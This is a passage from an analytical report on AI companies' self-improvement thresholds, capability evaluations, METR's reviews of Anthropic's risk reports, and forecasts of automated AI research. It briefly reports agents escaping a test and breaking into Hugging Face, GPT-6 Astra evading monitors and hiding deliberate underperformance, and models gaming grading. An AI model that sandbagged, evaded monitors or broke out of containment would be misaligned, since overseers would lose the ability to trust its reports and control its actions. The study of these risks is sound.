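OpenAI's threshold also requires a larger speedup than Anthropic's, a factor of five rather than two, as *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, points out. By Amdahl's law, AI must take over at least half of the work to double the pace and at least four fifths to multiply it by five, even if it does its share instantly. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while people still did nearly half of the research.

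METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to that threshold, but it compared recent progress with the trend just before it rather than with 2018 to 2024. Reasoning models had already sped up progress, so the ratio to the older pace may well be above two. Part of that increase would come from a better training method that people invented, whereas the threshold concerns what AI systems themselves can do. Anyone applying the threshold has to decide which baseline to use and how much of the speedup to attribute to AI systems, and either decision could change whether the threshold has been met.

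The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that structure with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. OpenAI still has a rule for halting development, but according to *OpenAI's red line*, the framework never defines the protections that would let work resume.

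Google DeepMind's 2025 update extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, which matters because a model can speed up AI research without being sold. In April 2026, the company also introduced tracked capability levels in some areas, according to a later addition to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the AI research part of the framework, the tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). A similar level for research ability would be a natural place to record results such as solved open problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. For the acceleration threshold, the company must judge, among other things, how much faster counts as "substantially" faster.

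### How OpenAI and Anthropic judged their 2026 models

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High capability for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests. The one closest to daily research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

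The other four tests cover engineering and model training. In one, the agent writes kernels (small programs that run a model's basic calculations) for OpenAI's own hardware. Another resembles the NanoGPT speedrun, but the agent has one graphics processor and its score is the percentage it cuts from the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original. OpenAI adds that success at this scale doesn't show that a model can design and run a frontier training run.

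A third is a five-hour version of PostTrainBench, in which a judge gives the agent a score of zero if it cheats. The last consists of 72 machine learning competition problems.

None of the five tests is a mathematical problem, and OpenAI's assessment of self-improvement cites no solved open problem for or against a High rating, although the launch announcement mentioned that Astra had helped to solve long-standing ones. Leaving these problems out of the assessment was reasonable given how OpenAI defines High, since proving theorems isn't what a research engineer does for a colleague. However, all five tests have answers that someone can score, which is also one of the main weaknesses of mathematics as evidence. The tests can show that a model is a good engineering assistant, but they would be poor evidence that it could replace a research scientist, who also has to decide which experiments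 are worth running.

The newsletter Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the same model as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. His description is consistent with the rating, because High requires something like a mid-career engineer and an intern is more junior. But a classification like this depends heavily on the job title in the definition.

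On November 17, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to decide on High from those that are only informative. The Riemann proof can hardly have influenced the rating, because Alpöge and Claude had reached it only the day before. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, but doubts that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

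OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at High that it has deployed externally, so an internal model could have reached High earlier.

These ratings get little outside scrutiny. *OpenAI's red line* notes that in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no external evaluator had examined. The GPT-6 Astra card includes outside tests of biology by SecureBio and of cybersecurity by Irregular, but OpenAI chose the five self-improvement tests itself. This is a weakness because the company that picks the tests also faces the consequences of a High rating.

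Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers the period to July 15, assesses the danger from its models together rather than sorting them into the same kind of tiers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three routes to catastrophe that the report considers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) The post describes the report as treating automated R&D less formally than misalignment. The report also covers two internal models, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and Anthropic judged one of them slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

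### What the Riemann proof and the October release could count toward

OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, and Claude clearly helped Alpöge a great deal. If a model can supply tens of technical steps to an expert in number theory, it can probably do something similar for some AI researchers. But there is no measurement of how much more those researchers get done. The threshold also requires help equivalent to an engineer's for every researcher, and Alpöge is one unusually gifted person who spent weeks on one problem.

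The October release seems to fit Google DeepMind's automation threshold better. Most of its results came from a single prompt to a single agent, at a low cost per solution. That cost appears relevant because Google DeepMind's definition includes a condition on cost, but the price of a proof doesn't cover the experiments on which a team that improves AI systems spends much of its budget. A model that automated the team's thinking but wasted the team's chips could be far more expensive than the people it replaced.

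Mathematical results are most relevant to OpenAI's phrase "superhuman research-scientist", which its framework uses to define fully automated AI research. A mathematician who had produced the October results alone would be the most productive in history. But proving theorems that no person could prove shows superhuman performance at only part of a scientist's work, and in a field other than AI. The model didn't choose its questions or run experiments whose results were hard to interpret.

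The same evidence could support a different verdict if OpenAI counted narrow skills. *OpenAI's red line* argues that if the phrase means something different in kind from today's narrow superhuman skills, the framework should state the criterion. Without one, a company could always point to some part of the job that its model still does badly, while a critic could point to another part that it does better than anyone. Fable 5.2 failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in the same month as the Riemann proof, which shows how uneven AI abilities can be.

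A similar argument over wording has already happened in cybersecurity, where people could agree on what AI agents had done and still disagree about which category it fell into. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was then treating its newest model as being in the High category. One condition for the Critical category is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. One expert told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the definition might require a more severe kind of flaw than the agents had used. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

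The cybersecurity tests also offer a model for measuring research autonomy. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a web browser and told it to find a way to break into it. Experts watched for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI forbade them to offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A comparable experiment in AI research would give an agent a broad goal, such as finding a better training method, and bar the staff from suggesting one. The Riemann proof, by contrast, mixes Alpöge's ideas with Claude's.

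No theorem can by itself meet the threshold clauses that require an effect on the pace of AI progress. Meeting them would take evidence that models which got better at open problems also caused AI to improve faster.

### METR's review and the argument from limited capability

A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't cause harm, because it wouldn't try to, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, but noted that the evidence might still support the earlier rating. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, gave as its best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards.

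METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 2% chance that it could carry out such aims, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a new model has a 40% chance of being able to carry them out, the risk rises to 2%, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse. The first risk was low mainly because the model was unlikely to be capable enough, and companies are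 spending billions of dollars to make models more capable.

The rise can also happen faster than anyone can write a report. METR published its review 97 days after the period Anthropic's report covered. OpenAI's staff switched to a further trained model partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, so a test on the first day would have measured a weaker model. Open-problem results have repeatedly surprised specialists over the past year, so we should be less confident in anyone's predictions about what the next model won't be able to do.

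The abilities that make a misaligned model dangerous are mainly deceiving people, getting around security and keeping a plan going unnoticed, rather than doing mathematics. A surprising theorem shows that mathematical ability has grown unexpectedly. This should make us less sure about the other abilities, but we can't infer from it how much they have grown. The July break-in at Hugging Face is much more direct evidence about getting around security.

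Anthropic handles the problem of timing mainly by repeatedly updating its argument. Its policy requires regular reports, and the August one covered unreleased models. Outside reviewers can also influence a report while it is being written. METR (2026) reviewed two successive unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Still, each report describes a particular period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered just four weeks.

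OpenAI hopes instead for protections that improve along with its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that works, a jump in capability would strengthen the defending models as well as the models they defend against. OpenAI's own results give some reason for doubt. GPT-6 Astra leaves less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor did, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading them in some tests.

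### Whether a solved problem should trigger new tests

One possible policy is to require the company to test a model directly on AI research within a fixed time after the model produces a major result on an open problem. The alternative is to ignore such achievements and change the assessment only when the results of direct tests change. A theorem alone would not settle the model's classification under either policy, but the first would lead the company to test sooner.

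Testing is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that a model has crossed a threshold unnoticed, d is the chance that new tests would reveal it, L is the loss avoided by finding out now, and c is the cost of testing. For example, if the tests cost $1 million and catch half of the cases, and early discovery avoids a $1 billion loss, testing is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2%. Actual tests can cost far less. The agents in the shadow evaluations each had $3,000 of model credits, although experts also spent time grading them.

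A company needs much stronger evidence to justify acting as though the model had already crossed the threshold. If precautions cost $200 million in the same example, they are worth taking only when p is above 20%. Such precautions can be expensive. In August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing that the monitored models used. A false alarm can also delay safety research, because that research runs on the same machines, although OpenAI moved it to its new secure systems first.

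The August episode is also a precedent for acting on an early sign. OpenAI announced, before it had finished testing, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, and it immediately extended its monitoring. It reached that judgment on August 7 and published the completed assessment on September 3. The early sign was performance at cybersecurity itself, so it deserved a stronger response than a theorem would.

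The argument for ignoring mathematical results is that direct tests measure the capability the threshold covers, while an open-problem result is evidence of that capability only through a long chain of assumptions. Too many alarms would also lead staff to treat the tests as a formality. In November 2026 such results came days apart, so if each had triggered a new round of testing, the rounds would have overlapped.

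A better trigger would depend on how the result came about, not how famous it is. For example, a company might run new tests the first time one of its models solves a major problem without a person supplying the approach, solves many from single prompts, or chooses a worthwhile problem by itself. The unit distance result would have met the first condition in May, and the October release would have met the second. The Riemann proof, the most celebrated result, would have been a weaker trigger because Alpöge guided it closely.

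Direct tests can also miss abilities that a model hides. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model can hide deliberate underperformance on tests when testers push it to do so. If a model did this unprompted, a low score on research tasks would be misleading, and the company might have no reason to look again. A model can't fake a valid proof of a previously unproved theorem. If it did strong mathematics but scored surprisingly low on research tasks, the gap might just reflect the difference between the two kinds of work, but the company would have good reason to check that the model was trying.

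Timing matters most for models that the public can't use. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model, and outsiders learned something about its abilities from them before any system card was published. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High six weeks later. Nobody outside the company can tell whether direct tests of the October model would also have led to a High rating, but running them would have answered that question sooner. Waiting for the next release to run tests is a particularly poor rule for automated AI research, since a company can benefit from a model's research for months without selling access to the model.

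For the same reason, the trigger has to apply to a company's unpublished results too. Otherwise the company could avoid the tests by keeping a proof secret, or by not giving its newest model any open problems. An outside evaluator would need regular access to a list of the problems the company had tried, including the failures, and companies currently publish very little of this information. The evaluator could also use the list to check whether success at open problems had come before success on research tests, and drop the trigger if it repeatedly led to tests of models that hadn't changed.

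## Forecasts: how far solved problems should move expected dates

Whether a company should test a model early depends partly on how soon it expects automated AI research. Hardly anyone predicted the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Whether this suggests that forecasts of automated AI research are also too late depends on what the forecasters got wrong and why.

### What forecasters expected in mathematics

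The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed. According to Williams, superforecasters in the panel's thirteenth wave gave a 10% chance that a further Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Alpöge released his proof after that forecast.

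Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were further off. In November 2025, the median forecast from a small group of users on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, was December 2059. Mowshowitz reports that the site's forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users rarely update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the proof. Claude, when asked how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, answered 0.05%. The biggest flaw in that estimate was that it didn't account for how seldom people ask such a question unless something has happened.

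Some of the low forecasts reflect the question's rules for what counts as solved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a Millennium Problem only a 2% chance of being solved by 2027 but a 40% chance by 2030. He took "solved" to require approval by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes and waits at least two years after publication before approving a solution. On that reading, Navier–Stokes can't count before late 2028, so a forecaster who gave 2027 almost no chance will be right. Mayland's 40% was about twice the panel's median. He gave the most weight to a statement in early 2025 by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

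### Whether the same forecasters underrate AI research

Forecasters have a more mixed record on programming and AI research. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test on which the best model scored 82%.

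Late in 2025, LEAP's experts expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This was less progress than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

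Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also found that her software forecast was too cautious. In January 2026, she expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

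Other forecasts were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions in February and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Even in mathematics, progress was uneven. According to Metaculus, Epoch AI counted at most one problem in its open-problems collection as solved by AI at the start of May 2026.

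Forecasters have underrated AI at several kinds of work, most severely at famous mathematical problems. Anyone correcting forecasts of automated AI research for past errors should use the errors about programming and research engineering, which are smaller and include both underestimates and overestimates.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two years, and then hears about a new mathematical result. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

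If automation has a 20% chance of being near, it is near in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. Suppose the result would occur in 30% of those 20 futures and 10% of the other 80, a likelihood ratio of 3. It then occurs in 6 futures where automation is near and 8 where it is not, so seeing it raises the chance that automation is near to 6/14, or 43%. If the result would instead occur in 50% of the 20 futures and 40% of the other 80, the ratio is only 1.25. It then occurs in 10 futures where automation is near and 32 where it is not, so seeing it raises the chance to only 10/42, or 24%.

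The calculation is shorter with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

A surprising result can still have a low likelihood ratio. Suppose two forecasters each gave a 20% chance that automated AI research was near and about a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The first put the chance of a solution at 21% if automated AI research was near and 7% if it wasn't. The second put it at 12% and 9.5%. The Riemann proof surprised both equally, but it should raise the first forecaster's probability that automated AI research is near from 20% to 43%, and the second's only to about 24%.

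Judging by the reasons they wrote down in 2025, the LEAP experts who gave low forecasts should change their expected dates more than those who gave high ones. Many of the low forecasters thought that a Millennium Problem required deep conceptual breakthroughs, and several said that AI would need an entirely new architecture to produce them. They would presumably have expected the same limitation to hold back AI research, so the results of 2026 removed one of their main reasons for doubt. The high forecasters often pointed out that mathematics is clearly structured and easy to verify. They were right, but for a reason that applies to only part of AI research, so they have less cause to change their dates.

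Some people responded to the proof by suggesting that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected. Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Soares accepts the point but says that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier to find than expected too. This is possible, but we have better evidence about how hard it is to improve AI algorithms. Researchers have done so year after year and measured the gains, whereas estimates of the hypothesis's difficulty rested on 167 years without a proof. The proof should therefore change our estimate for the hypothesis more than our estimate for AI algorithms.

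### Several results from one leap

Several famous results came in quick succession in autumn 2026, including Navier–Stokes, the October release, the Riemann proof and VP ≠ VNP. If these four were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 3⁴ = 81. That would raise the forecaster's odds from 0.25 to 20.25, or from a probability of 20% to 95%.

That calculation counts much of the same evidence four times. Suppose all four results depended on a single leap in AI's mathematical ability, which had a 60% chance of happening if automated AI research is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. For simplicity, suppose also that the leap made all four results certain and that none could have happened without it. The first result shows that the leap has happened, which raises the probability that automated AI research is near from 20% to 43%. The other three add nothing,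 because after the leap we would expect them whether or not automation is near.

The real results overlap less completely, because they came from two companies and involved very different amounts of human help. But the companies train similar models in similar ways, and Alpöge may have started from an argument in OpenAI's October release. A further result deserves extra weight if it answers a question that the earlier ones left open. For example, it could show that AI can choose a good problem or succeed where nobody has a reliable checker, which another Lean proof of a famous theorem would not do.

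### Whether it matters that people named the Riemann hypothesis in advance

Yudkowsky gives the proof extra weight because, he says, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Bauschard (2026) makes the same argument in *The Riemann Hypothesis Has (Likely) Fallen?* and contrasts the hypothesis with benchmarks that researchers choose only after AI has done something impressive.

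A feat is stronger evidence if someone named it in advance than if commentators picked it out afterwards. Suppose there are 20 equally impressive feats, and each independently has a 30% chance of happening if automation is near and a 10% chance if it isn't (these numbers are also invented). If someone names one of them in advance and it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3. If commentators wait and then point to whichever feat happens, the ratio is only 1.14, because the chance of at least one happening is 99.9% if automation is near and 88% if it isn't.

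It is less clear that people named just one problem, or that they named it as a sign of automated AI research. Williams recalls that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The story shows how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. Any sufficiently hard problem would work in its place, and the story doesn't imply that an AI that finds the proof is close to automating AI research.

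The mathematician Andrew Sutherland came closer to naming a warning sign when he said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Häggström dates the remark to 2024 and Bauschard to May 2026, both before the proof. The colleagues Aaronson remembers from twenty years ago were thinking of the Millennium Problems in general.

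Häggström had also meant to cite a 2019 blog post by the writer Scott Alexander as an early mention of the Riemann hypothesis, but found when he looked it up that Alexander's example was P versus NP. This mistake is easy to make after the Riemann hypothesis has been resolved, so claims about what people named in advance need to be checked against what they wrote.

A short list is still much better than no list. If people had named three of the 20 feats, the chance of at least one happening would be 66% if automation is near and 27% if it isn't, a ratio of 2.4. The bigger weakness is that the 30% and 10% could be wrong even if someone named the problem early. If the proof was almost as likely with automated AI research far off as with it near, its ratio is close to 1 no matter when anyone named it. Sutherland also spoke of an AI that can prove the hypothesis, whereas an expert gave Claude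 the initial direction.

Problems named in advance can also provide evidence against skeptics' views. Häggström recounts that in September 2024, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who found that suggestion misleading was in effect predicting that AI wouldn't solve it soon, and should now be somewhat less confident in their view of AI's limits.

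### Dated forecasts of automated AI research

Most forecasters who brought their dates forward in 2026 did so because of progress in software or measurements of research speed. In 2025, Greenblatt had lowered his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 25% to about 15%, because progress on software tasks was slower than he had thought possible. In spring 2026 he almost doubled his probability for the same date, partly because AI had succeeded at large software tasks that are easy to check.

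The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. They cited the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's time horizons, which had been doubling faster than they had assumed.

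By mid-August, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture and OpenAI had published its ten advances. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier. Their favorite method takes how much AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts 1 and projects the remainder forward using its doubling time. To illustrate with invented numbers, if engineers work twice as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work eight times as fast after about 17 months. Theorems are not an input to this method, so a theorem can affect the forecast only if the ability that produced it also speeds up coding. The small change in August is therefore only weak evidence that the group considered the theorems and found them unimportant.

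The big change in forecasts came on November 10, ten days before the Riemann proof. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely than have the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

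Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress might imply an even larger speedup in algorithmic progress. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose algorithms normally contribute 60 units of progress a year and computing power 40. If the total doubles to 200 and computing power still contributes 40, algorithms must contribute 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

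She then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, researchers who work a times as fast find improvements a^s times as fast, and equal importance means s = 0.5. Researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast to find improvements 2 to 3 times as fast. Because the easy improvements run out sooner at the higher pace, she raises her guess for the required speedup to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

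Each step adds uncertainty, and outsiders can't see most of METR's best evidence. But the argument starts from the pace of AI progress, so it doesn't need the long inference from theorems to AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

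| Forecaster | When | Change | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Chance of full automation by the end of 2028 almost doubled | Included AI's success at easily checked software tasks |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Time horizons and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
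| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher now likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress |
| Häggström | November 22, 2026 | Still within months | Mathematics, with software engineering and cybersecurity |

Häggström is the clearest example of a forecaster who cites open problems. But he had already written about very short timelines, so the proof strengthened his existing view, and he doesn't quantify the change. Yudkowsky also cites the proof and says the danger could arrive unpredictably soon, but he doesn't give a date.

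Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years (*Sock puppets*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his predictions as one of the most prominent reactions to METR's findings and reports that he thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. The two statements are compatible because a takeover could be possible within a year but likely only over a longer period. Christiano says he worries that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast therefore depends on how AI will behave as well as how soon it will become very capable, so it doesn't give a date for automated AI research.

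Jack Clark and Marina Favaro were less specific in their June post for Anthropic. They wrote that an AI system able to design and build its own successor was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In their timeline of AI development, they dated that stage "20XX?".

Surveyed experts expected much slower progress, at least before the autumn. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. To qualify, a single system must beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. AI could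 automate AI research long before it met that standard in law, teaching and management, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement.

The same experts also seem to have underestimated progress in software. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at just over three hours. If that figure doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo assumed in April for METR's time horizon, it would pass eight hours within about six months.

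Some people had reasons not to change their forecasts. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) discusses the unit distance result and Anthropic's cryptanalysis but still judges AI models far less capable than experienced academic mathematicians. That judgment looks poor after the events of the next three months. Marcus kept his view after the Riemann proof because Alpöge had guided the work and few fields have anything like Lean. His reasons hold up better because they concern the step from mathematics to other work, so another theorem wouldn't refute them.

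The forecaster Robert de Neufville did change his mind, but about AI's ability at forecasting rather than AI research. A year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed unable to produce insights near the frontier of knowledge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says that their success at important open problems has removed that objection. He also had direct evidence from a forecasting competition in which AI systems held five of the top ten places. It seems sensible to use theorems the same way in forecasts of AI research, as evidence against general claims about what AI will never do, and to judge how close AI is to automating research by testing it on research tasks.

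### The odds on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but nobody knows a method that can quickly solve every very large sudoku. Most experts believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

In the last week of November 2026, the probability on a real-money prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Moving from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to over 50% (better than even odds) would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 19. The Riemann proof and VP ≠ VNP are much closer to P versus NP than to AI research, so they deserve a higher ratio here than in forecasts of automated AI research, but 19 is a lot for one week. Traders might also have suspected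 that a company already had a proof. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks that 5% was too low and that the probabilities for 2029 and later are still too low.

Two of the best-known experts on P versus NP drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Aaronson wrote in a November 25 blog post that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), agrees that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

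Fortnow's reason carries weight because complexity theorists have proved that several standard kinds of argument can't settle the question. Yet Tao had also expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new mathematics or an unknown connection between fields, and a proof arrived within months. How far to trust Fortnow's prediction depends on whether people's lack of promising approaches is still good evidence of what AI will find.

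If Aaronson is right, the proof will be an even greater mathematical achievement than VP ≠ VNP. But it should change forecasts of automated AI research much less, because anyone who has already accounted for this year's leap in mathematical ability would expect more theorems.
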